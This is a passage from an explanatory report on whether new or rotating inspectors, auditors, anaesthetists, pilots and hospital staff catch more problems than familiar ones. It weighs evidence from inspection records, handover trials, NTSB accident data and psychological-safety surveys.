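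The possibility that new inspectors were sent to worse restaurants is easier to address. Florida gave inspectors territories near their homes to reduce travel, and a restaurant's previous violations barely predicted whether a new inspector would come next. Jin and Lee also looked at changes of inspector that followed retirements or new hires in the area, which no restaurant could have influenced, and new inspectors still recorded more violations. In the factory study, managers at the auditing company said they chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader on each team.

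Friendliness is harder to rule out. Jin and Lee argue that Florida restaurants had little to gain from winning over an inspector. Only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate branch of the agency set the amount. A restaurant that wanted to bribe an inspector would also have done best to start on her first visit. This is a good argument against bribery but a weaker one against ordinary goodwill. An inspector who remembers a pleasant owner may overlook a minor violation without being paid. The speed of the decline is some evidence against goodwill, because a friendship would probably deepen over several visits.

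Short and her co-authors say they cannot tell from their data why familiar auditors record fewer violations. Another of their results suggests that friendliness, or something like it, could play a part. Teams recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, which is twice the effect of familiarity. Who pays presumably affects what auditors look for or write down, rather than what they are able to see.

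The two studies found opposite patterns for people who are new to the trade as well as to the site. In Florida, inspectors who had done 30 inspections or fewer recorded 18 to 27 per cent more violations than others. In the factories, teams with longer-serving auditors recorded more, although each extra year of service added less. Short and her co-authors report an explanation for the Florida pattern from earlier research on government inspectors: beginners cite everything because they lack the confidence to decide which violations matter. But experience helps when a site has something to hide. Managers told Short's team that auditors learn with experience to detect child labour even when no children are working on the day of the audit.

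### Whether the extra findings matter

A count of violations cannot show whether new inspectors are better at spotting problems or just have a lower threshold for recording them, and so write down more trivia. Someone has to compare the inspections with what happened afterwards to find out.

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah followed medical device plants inspected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test how well inspection results predicted later product recalls. Their statistical model estimates a plant's *recall hazard*, the rate at which recalls occur at a given time, and allows for repeated recalls at the same plant. According to an announcement carried by DOTmed (2017), the data covered seven years, 4,767 inspections, 2,244 plants and 2,863 recalls.

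An investigator's result predicted recalls well on her first visit to a plant but became unreliable on return visits. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) quotes Ball as saying that a plant's recall risk also rose with repeat visits by the same investigator, whatever result she gave it. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that recall hazard rose by 21 per cent when the same investigator came a second time and by 57 per cent after her third inspection.

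Returning investigators' results no longer predicted recalls well, which is the best evidence in these records that familiarity does more than make inspectors lenient. If these investigators had only raised their threshold for reporting problems, they would have reported fewer but still given worse results to worse plants, and those results should still have predicted recalls reasonably well. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a returning investigator who saw every problem but passed nearly every plant would also produce results that predict little.

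In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Ball said that recalls are a more objective outcome than violation counts because they are hard to manipulate, and that a falling count may only mean that a plant has improved. Siemsen suggested in the same article that plant managers may relax their standards once they get to know an investigator. If so, the plant itself gets worse, which would explain why the hazard rises regardless of what the investigator reports.

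The way the FDA assigns investigators could also explain part of that rise. If it tends to send an investigator back to a plant where she found trouble, repeat visits will cluster at plants that were heading for a recall anyway. This would not so easily explain why her inspection results stop predicting which of those plants have a recall.

The announcement claimed that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent. Simple arithmetic gives less. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits, 1,285 second visits and 285 later ones. If plants were otherwise alike and the hazard were 21 per cent higher after a second visit and 57 per cent higher after any later one, the average hazard would be

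(3,197 × 1 + 1,285 × 1.21 + 285 × 1.57) ÷ 4,767 ≈ 1.09

times the hazard after a first visit. Making every visit a first visit would then cut recalls by about 8 per cent. The true figure could be higher if plants with many recalls also have many repeat visits, but then it becomes harder to say which causes which.

Some hazards never enter inspection records because they break no rule, so studies that count violations miss them. The National Insulation Association's *A "Fresh Eyes" Approach to Safety Audits* (2019), an article on rotating safety staff between building sites, describes a site superintendent who usually worked on microprocessor plants. On a temporary transfer, he noticed a risky method of containing chemicals. It complied with the regulations, and the company had inspected it several times without concern. The project manager looked into it and agreed that the superintendent's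 method was better. This is an anecdote from an advocate of rotation, but Vaughan's finding that NASA's managers had followed the rules suggests that such hazards can be among the most serious.

### Compulsory rotation of audit partners

Financial auditing has the best-known rule against familiarity. An *audit partner* is the senior accountant who is responsible for a company's audit and signs the report. Since 2004, China has required listed companies to change their signing partners every five years, and a partner who rotates off must wait two years before returning to the same client.

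Lennox, Wu and Zhang tested this rule in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* using records of audit adjustments, the corrections auditors require in a client's draft accounts. These records are unusually useful because they show errors the auditor caught. They found that audit quality was higher in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner.

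Supporters of rotation also expect an improvement before the change, which fresh eyes cannot explain. Lennox and colleagues describe this as a peer review effect. An audit partner who knows that a successor will soon go through her files has a reason to leave nothing embarrassing in them. An insider may therefore look harder because a newcomer is coming, and an organization that wanted this benefit could announce the change well in advance. Restaurant inspectors would feel less of this effect because they seldom know who will come next or when.

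The benefit also varies by place. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, followed 273 Chinese listed companies from 2004 to 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, most clearly in provinces with weak legal institutions and an audit market not dominated by a few firms. It did not improve in provinces with more developed legal institutions. This pattern fits friendliness with clients better than a failure to notice errors. Courts that punish a compliant auditor give her a reason to stay strict with a client she knows, but if long-serving partners had stopped noticing errors, rotation should have helped everywhere.

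*Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that clients forced to accept larger adjustments just before the two-year break ended were more likely to get their former partner back, and that returning partners tended to treat those clients more favourably. A short break restored some caution in Vance's experiment, but two years away did not do the same for the auditors, presumably because time away can renew a partner's attention without making her forget the people she knows.

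Rotation may also fail when the replacement knows the predecessor well, because a new audit partner may hesitate to expose a friend's mistakes. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between incoming and outgoing auditors in China cast doubt on how well the rotation rule works.

A five-year term also preserves little of the advantage that Jin and Lee found. Suppose that a partner does one audit a year and that her first look finds 15 per cent more than any later one. Her average over the five years is then only 3 per cent higher than if partners never rotated. Florida had no fixed rotation cycle, yet its inspectors were new in more than a quarter of visits. Long terms are better suited to breaking up relationships and ensuring that someone eventually reads the predecessor's files than to providing fresh eyes.

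Some rules rotate the inspecting firm rather than the individual inspector. According to Short and her co-authors, California's greenhouse gas regulation requires companies to hire a new firm every six years to verify their emissions. The new verifier is then less likely to be a close colleague of the old one, but the old firm takes everything it learned about the site with it.

### What rotation costs

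Opponents of compulsory rotation object mainly to this loss of knowledge. A returning auditor knows how a client keeps its books and where it has made mistakes before. Several managers of factory-auditing firms told Short and her co-authors that sending the same auditor back could make an audit faster and cheaper, because she already knew the building and the staff. Few of them worried that it would affect what she found.

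In Florida, a new inspector learned little from her predecessor's report, which consisted mostly of yes-or-no answers to 55 printed items and didn't describe the layout of the premises or how it related to a violation. A fuller report would save her time, but it would also show her where to look, and she might then search much as a returning inspector does. To avoid this, she could inspect first and read the old report before she leaves.

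Rotating inspectors would also mean more travel, leaving time for fewer inspections. In any one year, Florida inspectors each did 80 to 90 per cent of their work in just four postcode areas. If a new inspector finds 15 per cent more violations than a returning one, an agency that always sent someone new would find more overall only if the extra travel reduced its inspections by less than 13 per cent. Florida already had too few staff to give every restaurant the two inspections a year that state law required, so 20 to 40 per cent got only one regular inspection.

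Jin and Lee simulated what would happen if the state assigned inspectors at random within each district. More than 80 per cent of visits would then be by a new inspector, and inspectors would record 11 per cent more non-critical violations and 18 per cent more critical ones. They compared this with keeping the assignments and making every inspector as strict as the strictest, which would produce an increase 12 to 17 times as large. No training course could make every inspector that strict, and a good part of the increase might be trivia. Still, an agency whose inspectors differ as much as Florida's could find more violations for the same money by training its lenient inspectors than by rotating them, unless training cost more than 12 to 17 times as much.

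## Crew, handover and injury records: the benefits and costs of unfamiliar people

Records of surgery, flights and injuries show the harm that unfamiliar people cause, which inspection records leave out. A new inspector walks round a site while the people who know it carry on working, but a relief anaesthetist or a pilot joining a new crew takes over part of the work, and anything she hasn't been told can do harm within minutes.

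### Changing the anaesthetist during an operation

During a long operation, a colleague may take over from the anaesthetist for a break or at the end of her shift. The colleague is experienced but new to this operation. She can also skip two of the four steps between a hazard and its repair, because if she finds a disconnected breathing tube, she can reconnect it without having to persuade anyone. Fresh eyes should therefore be most likely to help in handovers like this.

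In the 1970s, researchers interviewed anaesthetists at an urban teaching hospital about mishaps they remembered, and collected 359 preventable incidents. Most involved human error, such as using the wrong syringe or accidentally changing the gas flow. Relief anaesthetists there uncovered errors more often than they caused them. In early results from a second hospital, changes of staff caused as many incidents as they brought to light. The researchers thought that the two hospitals handed patients over differently, and that relief was good practice only if staff transferred information and authority carefully.

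Remembered incidents probably make bringing in a relief anaesthetist seem safer than it is. If she spots an error, she knows about it and may be glad to tell others, but if her predecessor forgets to mention an allergy and the patient does badly the next day, perhaps nobody connects the two.

Hospital records avoid this problem because they show what happened to patients, whether or not anybody noticed an error. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* examined 138,932 adults who had surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. Of the patients with no handover, 8.8 per cent died in hospital or had a major complication, compared with 11.6 per cent of those with one handover and 21.2 per cent of those with the most. Much of this rise came from differences between the patients and their operations. After adjustment for these differences, each handover was associated with about 8 per cent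 higher odds of death or a major complication.

Ontario's records look worse for handovers. The province pays a replacement anaesthetist under a separate billing code, so researchers can count *complete handovers*, in which the first anaesthetist leaves the operation and does not return. Among 313,066 adults who had major surgery there between 2009 and 2015, 44 per cent of those with a complete handover died, were readmitted to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29 per cent of the rest.

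But the operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 for the others, and 42 per cent were urgent, compared with 27 per cent. Adjusting for these and other recorded differences cut the gap from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8. Handovers may not have caused all of the remaining gap, because the records could have missed other differences. For example, an operation that goes badly takes longer and is more likely to run past the end of somebody's shift, in which case the trouble causes the handover. Adjusting for the length of the operation removes only part of this problem, because billing records do not show whether a six-hour operation was expected to take six hours or three.

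A third set of records shows no harm from handovers. *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2016) analysed 140,754 operations in Tennessee, about as many as the Cleveland study, using a similar method. Each additional handover was associated with slightly lower odds of death or serious complications (odds ratio 0.957, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.895 to 1.022), which is consistent with no effect. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Cleveland. Either the hospitals handed over differently, or the two studies' adjustments removed different amounts of the underlying difference between patients.

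### What happened when chance decided who handed over

A randomized trial can settle this for the patients it includes, because chance alone decides which operations have a handover. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) reports one such trial, HandiCAP, at 12 German hospitals. It assigned 1,817 adults, nearly all with severe underlying illness, to a complete handover or to none. The typical handover came 144 minutes after the start of the anaesthetic. Within 30 days, 30 per cent of patients in the handover group and 33 per cent in the other group had died, been readmitted to hospital or had a serious complication. The difference of 2.5 points in favour of handover had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.8 points in favour to 1.9 points against. Fewer patients died in the handover group, 2.1 per cent against 3.4, but that difference could also easily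 have been chance.

The result is hard to reconcile with Ontario's, because the trial's interval allows at most 1.9 percentage points of harm, while the adjusted Ontario estimate runs from 4.5 to 9.1. It fits Cleveland's better. At the trial's rate of 33 per cent, Cleveland's 8 per cent higher odds would mean about 1.7 more patients in every hundred coming to harm, which is just inside the interval. A complete handover under the trial's conditions is therefore unlikely to be as dangerous as it appears in Ontario's records, but it could still do a little harm, or some good.

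The trial took place under favourable conditions. In a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials, Melanie Meersch-Dini, an anaesthetist who worked on the trial, said that it left out operations at night and at weekends, when tiredness and stress might make handovers more harmful. The investigators told staff what information to pass on but let them do it in their usual way. In Germany, one anaesthetist also stays in the operating theatre while a more senior one supervises three or four theatres at once. If only the anaesthetist in the theatre changed, someone who already knew the patient was still responsible for her. In Ontario, a single doctor usually looks after one patient directly, so more knowledge of the patient is lost when that doctor leaves.

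The three kinds of evidence also measure different things. The interviews counted errors that somebody recognized. The hospital records measured the net effect of handovers, mixed with the effects of whatever led to them. The trial measured the net effect separately, but only for daytime surgery in one country. Relief anaesthetists could catch many errors and still leave the average patient's outcome unchanged if enough information is lost at each handover.

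Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 operations have a hidden error when a relief anaesthetist could take over. If she catches half of the errors, she prevents 10 problems. But if one handover in a hundred loses something important, the 1,000 handovers also create 10 problems, and the total doesn't change. Relief can help only in the 20 operations with an error to find, while any of the 1,000 handovers can lose information. If half as many handovers lost something important, relief would be worthwhile, because it would prevent 5 more problems than it created. It would also be worthwhile if it were confined to operations in which the first anaesthetist is too tired to continue safely.

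Hospitals have tried to reduce the loss with checklists and scripts for what the outgoing person must say. *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, reports that every published study of such a script found that the process improved, for example because staff exchanged information better. Only a handful suggested that patients did better in the short term, and most studies compared a single hospital before and after a change, with no control group. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew someone was watching. A script may also have the same drawback as a fuller inspection report, since a successor who hears an odd reading explained away is less likely to question it.

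In principle, a short break offers much of the benefit of a permanent handover with fewer of the drawbacks. A colleague covers for 15 minutes and looks at the patient, the machine and the chart for the first time, and then the original anaesthetist, who already knows the case, returns. Patient Safety Solutions' *Yet Another Handoff* (2015), a consultancy's newsletter, distinguishes such breaks from permanent handovers and notes that the handover studies it discusses did not cover them. Evidence of harm from permanent handovers is therefore a poor reason to stop giving anaesthetists breaks. Breaks still require two exchanges of information instead of one, and surgeons sometimes find them distracting or find that the covering anaesthetist doesn't know what happened earlier in the operation.

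### Crews on their first day together

Airline pilots also work with people they have only just met. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain and first officer were on their first day flying together in 11 of the 15 accidents with data on this (73 per cent). They were on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 accidents with suitable data (44 per cent).

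Interpreting such a figure requires the *base rate*, which is how often crews are on their first day together when nothing goes wrong. If 73 per cent of all flying days were first days, the accident figure would be what one would expect. The same review found that 7 of 15 captains with full records had received at least one unsatisfactory rating in a past test, but the NTSB rightly drew no conclusion from this because it had no comparable figure for captains who hadn't crashed.

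For crew pairings, the NTSB estimated the base rate by asking airlines how long crews stayed together on average during one month of 1993. If new pairings are spread evenly over time, the share of first days is about 1/n, where n is the average number of days a pair flies together. A pair that flies together for ten days, for example, has one first day in ten. Four airlines supplied averages in flights, and two of them also supplied averages in days.

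Comparing the accident share with the base rate gives the accident rate of new pairs relative to other pairs. If a is the share of accidents that involved new pairs and b is the share of ordinary flying done by new pairs, then

relative rate = [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)].

When a is 11/15 and b is 30.3 per cent, the relative rate is 2.75 ÷ 0.435, or about 6. The table gives the NTSB's shares and the resulting relative rates.

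| The pair was on its | Share of accidents | Share of ordinary flying | Accident rate relative to other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day together | 73% (11 of 15) | 6.8% to 30.3% | 6 to 38 times |
| First flight together | 44% (7 of 16) | 2.8% to 10.5% | 7 to 27 times |

The ranges are wide mainly because the time a pair stayed together varied so much between airlines. It was about 15 days at one and about three at another. Comparing accidents from the 1980s with schedules from 1993 adds to the uncertainty.

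The accidents with missing data matter more, because investigators may have been more likely to record how long a crew had flown together when the pilots had only just met. In the worst case, none of the other 22 accidents happened on a first day, and the first-day share falls to 11 of 37, or 30 per cent, which is no higher than the base rate at the airline with the shortest pairings. The result for first flights is more robust, because even if none of the other 21 accidents happened on a first flight, the share is 7 of 37, or 19 per cent. At the highest base rate, that still implies about twice the accident rate of other pairs.

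New pairs may also differ from other pairs in more than familiarity. A recently hired first officer is new to every captain, and more than half of the first officers in these accidents were in their first year in the role. The NTSB could not say whether that proportion was unusual, because first officers' experience varied too much between the four airlines.

A simulator removes some of these doubts, since every crew can fly the same scenario. In 1986, according to the NTSB, Foushee and colleagues at NASA compared crews who had recently flown together with crews who had not. The familiar crews performed significantly better and made fewer serious errors. They were also more tired, having just come off duty, so rest cannot explain their advantage. Presumably each pilot had learned what the other was likely to do and when.

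Even so, neither comparison shows that pilots should fly with the same partner for years. At the airlines in the NTSB's sample, familiar pairs had typically known each other for days, which is long enough to learn how the other person works but hardly long enough to develop their own version of the rules. The evidence is therefore about the risks of a first day together, and a crew that has flown together for ten years could have problems that don't show up in these figures. Accident records also omit every flight on which a new first officer caught a captain's mistake and no accident followed.

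When the captain is flying, part of the first officer's job is to catch the captain's mistakes. Pilots usually take turns at the controls, so the captain flies about half the time, but the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents. The number was higher than half partly because captains often take over in bad weather and normally steer on the ground. The NTSB excluded every accident in which such a reason might apply, and the captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15.

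In 31 of the 37 accidents, at least one pilot failed to monitor or challenge the other's error. The errors that most often went unchallenged were the captain's failures to act, such as continuing an unstable approach instead of going around. These are hard to challenge because there is no single moment at which the captain does something wrong, and a first officer who hopes the captain is about to act can always wait a little longer. On their first day together, the first officer also doesn't know whether this captain usually acts this late. The NTSB counted first officers who missed the problem together with those who saw it and kept quiet, although cockpit voice recordings can sometimes show which happened.

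### New workers' own injuries

People who are new to a job are injured more often than established workers, especially in their first weeks. As with the crews, injury counts are meaningful only when compared with a base rate. If workers in their first month worked 3 per cent of the hours and suffered 9 per cent of the injuries (invented figures), their injury rate, by the formula used for the pilots, would be about 3.2 times everyone else's.

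A gap like this could have several causes, and not all of them count against the value of fresh eyes. New workers may not recognize the hazards, or they may recognize them but lack the practised movements that help experienced workers avoid injury. Their colleagues may also leave them the worst jobs, in which case they meet the most hazards and could have the most to report. Some of the gap may also arise because people who get hurt early often leave before they become established workers.

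Whatever the mix, the injuries are a harm of turnover that March's model of organizational learning left out. An employer who wants fresh eyes would do better to borrow an experienced person from another site for a one-day inspection than to put more beginners on the scaffolding.

### Adding a second look without replacing anyone

Maternity units in Britain use a *fresh eyes* check, which adds an unfamiliar person without losing what the familiar one knows. During many labours, a monitor records the baby's heart rate, and the midwife watches the trace for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. A second clinician also reviews the trace regularly, while the midwife stays with the woman throughout.

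Checking a fetal heart trace suits a newcomer. The trace can worsen slowly over hours, and the midwife who has watched it from the start may compare each stretch with the one just before and see little change. A colleague who has just arrived sees the whole strip at once. She needs to know only a few things about the labour to read it, and the midwife is there to correct her if she knows too little.

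In the invented example of 1,000 operations, suppose that a second anaesthetist looks in briefly while the first stays at work. She has less time than a replacement would, so she catches 8 of the 20 hidden errors instead of 10. But the first anaesthetist remains responsible for the patient, so the visit creates hardly any new problems. The result is nearly 8 fewer problems overall, whereas the complete handover produced no net reduction. The drawbacks are the time she spends and the false alarms she raises. In a maternity unit a false alarm can be serious, because it may lead doctors to perform a caesarean when the baby would have been fine without one.

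As with any pair of reviewers, the second look adds little if the midwife tells her colleague "it's been like this all night, we're happy with it" before the colleague has read the trace. Hospitals would also have to give the colleague a way to disagree that doesn't depend on rank, since whoever is free at four in the morning may well be more junior than the midwife.

A colleague from the same unit is new only to this trace. If the unit has come to accept a pattern as harmless, she will probably accept it too, and a second signature will make it look safer. A reviewer from another hospital might question the pattern, but she can't be on the ward every hour. A unit could use both, with colleagues checking individual traces during labour and outsiders reviewing a sample of old ones for patterns the unit has learned to ignore.

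## Surveys that follow newcomers: when they speak up and when they stop

A second midwife who sees something wrong in a trace helps only if she speaks up. In surveys, new staff generally feel safer about speaking up than colleagues who have been there for years, and many of them do. But they also hold a lot back, and their feeling of safety soon fades. The surveys only partly support the common assumption that newcomers keep quiet because they have the least standing and the most to lose.

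### New staff start out feeling safer

Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025), in *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, tracked psychological safety among more than 10,000 healthcare workers. The data came from the United States and ran from 2017 to 2021, according to CIPD, a British professional body for human resources. Staff in their first year reported higher psychological safety than longer-serving colleagues, but they lost this advantage as they stayed on and took years to regain it. *The Swoosh* (2024), a blog post named after the researchers' nickname for the drop, reports that recovery can take up to 20 years.

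Bransby and his co-authors used a multilevel growth model, which estimates how people's answers change over time while allowing for differences between individuals and departments. In its simplest form such a model is

score = overall average + department's difference + person's difference + (rate of change × time) + noise.

Without the department term, researchers could draw the wrong conclusion whenever new staff cluster in certain departments. If a friendly department happened to be hiring, for example, its good atmosphere would look like an effect of being new.

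The longer people had served, the more their scores depended on the individual and the less on the department. Newcomers also lost less psychological safety in departments where the climate of psychological safety was strong. A manager who makes a department safer to speak up in can therefore expect to help newcomers most, and may do little for long-serving staff whose views of the department are already settled.

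In *The Psychological Safety Scale of the Safety, Communication, Operational, Reliability, and Engagement*, Adair, Heath and colleagues (2022) analysed a 2016 survey answered by 10,627 of 13,040 staff at one American health system. Six questions asked about psychological safety, such as whether it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. The average score was 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. People with less than six months in their specialty scored significantly higher than every group with a year or more, including those with over 20 years.

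The published statistics put a ceiling on that gap. Time in the specialty accounted for only about 0.6 per cent of the variance in scores. A group that makes up a share p of the staff and scores g points above everyone else contributes p(1 − p)g² to the variance. The newest group was 3.8 per cent of the staff and the standard deviation was 20.87 points, so

0.038 × 0.962 × g² ≤ 0.0063 × 20.87²,

and g can be at most about 9 points. That is a modest difference, less than half a standard deviation. By comparison, differences between work settings accounted for 12 per cent of the variance.

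Adair and colleagues measured time in the specialty, not time with the employer. A nurse with 15 years of experience who changed hospitals a month ago would count as a veteran, so their result is mostly about novices. They suggest that new people may not yet have seen a leader ignore a concern, that nobody expects them to know everything, and that they have recently heard encouraging talk about speaking up at their induction. *Paradise Lost* offers a similar explanation, that newcomers get a period of grace in which they can admit uncertainty with little penalty, before colleagues start to judge them by the usual standards. It is also possible that people rate a job generously because they have only just chosen it, in which case a high score is weak evidence that they would challenge a surgeon.

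Among German doctors early in their careers, psychological safety was also lower in those who were older, had worked longer or were further into their training. *Psychological safety, job satisfaction, and the intention to leave among German early-career physicians* describes this result as unexpected. The doctors felt safest with their peers and least safe with their leaders, who are usually the ones able to fix a hazard.

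*Psychological Safety in Ghana*, however, cites earlier research in which people with longer service felt psychologically safer, with a correlation of 0.27. Both findings could be true. If psychological safety drops early and then rises for two decades, most people in an ordinary workforce are in the rising period, so a single correlation across all of them can be positive. But time alone may not cause the rise. Bård Fyhn, who studies psychological safety at the Norwegian School of Economics, told Halvorsen (2026), in *Years together don't make speaking up easier*, that what matters is how a team uses its time, for example whether its members invite different opinions.

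### A recovery that nobody experienced

Some of the recovery may come from people leaving. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Psychological safety at work is essential* describes a study by Kerrissey, Edmondson and others that linked psychological safety to keeping staff. If people who feel unsafe are more likely to resign, average psychological safety among those who remain will rise even if nobody feels safer.

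Suppose that 100 recruits join a hospital (again, the numbers are invented). Half start with a score of 80 and half with 60, so the average is 70. Everyone loses 10 points in the first year and never regains them. Each year, 10 per cent of the more confident group and 30 per cent of the less confident group leave. After one year, the average among those who remain is about 61. After ten years, about 17 of the confident recruits and only one or two of the others remain, and the average is 68.5. The average has almost returned to its starting point, even though everyone who stayed still scores 10 points lower than when they joined.

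Following the same individuals protects against this mistake only while the study lasts. The American data covered about four years, so researchers could not have observed anyone in it through a 20-year recovery. The later part of the curve must combine people who joined at different times, and those who joined in the 1990s and were still there in 2017 are a select group.

Surveys that match people's answers over time can leave out many staff. *Speaking Up and Taking Action* used a survey that 42,196 employees of a large health system answered in 2019 and 50,471 answered in 2021. The analysis kept 14,943 frontline staff who answered in both years. It deliberately excluded purely administrative staff, but it also missed anyone who resigned between the two surveys.

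Departures could also make the early drop look steeper than it is. Luu's engineers from well-run companies left because they couldn't change much. If the people who resign are mainly confident ones who spoke up and got nowhere, the average falls faster than any individual's score. The link with retention makes this less likely to be the general pattern, but a hospital could check by looking up the last survey answers of the people who had left.

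### More warnings, but no less silence

Newcomers can feel safe without speaking up. For *Exploring Newcomer Voice and Silence Dynamics*, Reissner, Guenter and de Jong (2024) surveyed 198 newcomers four times over their first seven to eight months about what they did. They tracked promotive voice, prohibitive voice and silence separately, using a growth model that lets the starting level and rate of change differ for each person.

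Promotive voice stayed about the same. Reissner and her co-authors checked this with an equivalence test, which, unlike an ordinary test, can show that any change is too small to matter. Prohibitive voice rose steadily. Silence did not change, although the researchers had expected it to.

Newcomers may have given more warnings because they recognized more problems as they learned the job, so the increase doesn't necessarily contradict the American findings, which suggest that their psychological safety should have been falling in those months. Suppose a newcomer recognizes four problems in her first month, mentions one and keeps three to herself. In her eighth month she recognizes six, mentions three and again keeps three to herself. Her warnings have tripled and her silence is unchanged, as in the survey, but the share she withholds has fallen from 75 to 50 per cent. If she had instead recognized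 twelve problems in her eighth month and mentioned three, her warnings would also have tripled, but she would still be withholding 75 per cent. Nobody counted the problems these newcomers faced, so we can't tell from the survey whether they became bolder or had more to report.

The study also found that newcomers who had settled in better made more suggestions throughout, but their warnings increased more slowly. Reissner and colleagues suggest that these newcomers had learned how risky it is to challenge the organization, while others still underestimated the risk. This fits the earlier finding that newcomers who received more explanation from insiders tended to reproduce existing practice. A manager could therefore be pleased with a recruit who is full of ideas and not notice that she has stopped raising problems.

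Another possible explanation, which would be worse for safety, is that well-socialized newcomers give fewer warnings because they no longer think anything is wrong. People who see a problem and decide not to mention it should report more silence as their warnings level off, but those who have come to see the problem as normal have nothing to withhold, so a questionnaire about silence would not detect them.

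Only 89 of the 198 newcomers were left in the fourth round. If those who had been snubbed were more likely to drop out, the rise in warnings would look steeper than it was. The participants came from an online panel, so the researchers could not compare their answers with those of colleagues or supervisors.

### The supervisor's part

Ning Li and Subra Tangirala also tracked people through their first six months in a new job, but they studied each newcomer together with her supervisor. According to *Here's What Happens When New Employees Speak Up*, an article from the University of Maryland's business school, many newcomers spoke up early on. Whether they continued depended on how inclined their supervisors were to initiate change themselves. Newcomers spoke up more each month under supervisors who welcomed change, but less and less under those who resisted it, where even outspoken recruits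 found it hard to keep going.

An average can hide such opposite spirals. Suppose that ten newcomers each start with four suggestions a month. Five have receptive supervisors and add half a suggestion every month, while the other five drop half a suggestion every month. By the sixth month the first five make 6.5 suggestions each and the others 1.5, but the average is still four. The flat line that Reissner and colleagues found for promotive voice may therefore hide a good deal of change among individual newcomers. An employer that tracked only the company-wide average would also miss it.

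This also complicates the four-step arithmetic, which gave speaking up and being heeded separate, fixed probabilities. If a supervisor who ignores one warning also makes the next less likely, the arithmetic understates the damage he does. Hazards a newcomer notices in her fifth month then go unreported because of how he reacted in her first. In that case, moving her to another supervisor might do more good than telling her again that the company values her opinion.

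Tangirala said that managers' performance improved when newcomers spoke up and declined when newcomers fell silent. He takes this as evidence that managers benefit from newcomers' ideas. That is plausible, but managers whose work is going well may also have more time and patience for suggestions.

The article is mostly about newcomers' ideas, and their warnings may follow a different pattern over time. A supervisor who loves change might be delighted by a recruit's proposal for a new rota, but much less pleased to hear that he created a danger by switching off an alarm last month.

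### Nursing students on the wards

Trainees are useful to study because they are new, see a lot, and depend on the people who assess them. Hoffmann, Schwarz and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking up about patient safety concerns*, surveyed nursing students in Graz, Austria, about a four-week period of work on hospital wards. Of the 212 students invited, 118 answered. Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019), in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, had asked nearly the same questions of 817 staff in Switzerland, who had worked at their hospitals for almost nine years on average.

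| At least once in the past four weeks | Nursing students, Graz | Staff, Swiss psychiatric hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Had a specific concern about patient safety | 80% | 65% |
| Saw colleagues break an important safety rule | 84% | 47% |
| Raised a specific concern | 76% | 72% |
| Kept a specific concern back | 71% | 25% |
| Challenged a colleague who broke a rule | 74% | 53% |
| Did not challenge a colleague who broke a rule | 70% | 25% |

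Three-quarters of the students had raised a concern, so newcomers do speak up. These students did so at least as often as the Swiss staff, but they were also far more likely to withhold concerns. Assuming that only people with a concern could withhold one, nearly nine in ten of the students who had a concern kept at least one to themselves, against about four in ten of the staff. The comparison is rough, because the hospitals differ in kind and country, and only 23 per cent of the Swiss staff answered. Even so, a manager in Graz who heard regularly from students could easily have concluded, wrongly, that they told him everything.

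The Swiss answers also give a reason for caution about such reports, because more people said they had raised a specific concern (572) than said they had had one (529). Some may have passed on a colleague's worry or counted routine remarks. Others may have given the answer that sounded more responsible.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared 44 students in their second or third semester with 70 in their fifth or sixth. On a seven-point scale, psychological safety averaged 5.3 in the earlier group and 4.5 in the later one. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so if the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen early student would feel safer than a randomly chosen later one about two times in three.

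There was little sign that the later students had stopped noticing problems. Eighty per cent of them had seen a potentially harmful error in the past four weeks, compared with 59 per cent of the earlier students, although the survey was so small that this difference could be due to chance. But fewer of the later students believed they had prevented an incident by speaking up (45 per cent, compared with 67 per cent of the earlier students). The survey asked 11 questions about behaviour, so one difference of that size could also arise by chance, which makes this result less reliable than the one on psychological safety.

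People on different wards face different hazards, but a *vignette*, a short invented case, presents everyone with the same one. The students imagined a senior doctor who forgot to disinfect his hands. Both groups rated the risk to the patient at 5.8 out of 7, and the later students found the scene more realistic. Yet the later students rated their likelihood of speaking up at 2.3, compared with 3.1 for the early students. Since both groups judged the same hazard equally dangerous, the difference must lie in the third step, saying so. People may not do what they predict, but someone who expects to stay silent when answering a questionnaire is unlikely to speak up on a ward round.

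Time on the ward doesn't seem to fully explain the decline in psychological safety, because students move between placements and a student in her sixth semester may be just as new to a ward as one in her second. Students seem to carry what they learned about speaking up from one ward to the next. In British research by Rees's group, which Hoffmann and colleagues cite, people on placements had explicitly asked nursing students to tolerate poor practice. If a hospital borrows an experienced nurse for her fresh eyes, she may see its hazards clearly but not mention them because of what she learned years ago on other wards.

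However, the survey compared two groups at one time and did not follow the same students, so the later group may always have felt less safe. It also ran from December 2019 to June 2020, when people in hospitals had other reasons to be tense.

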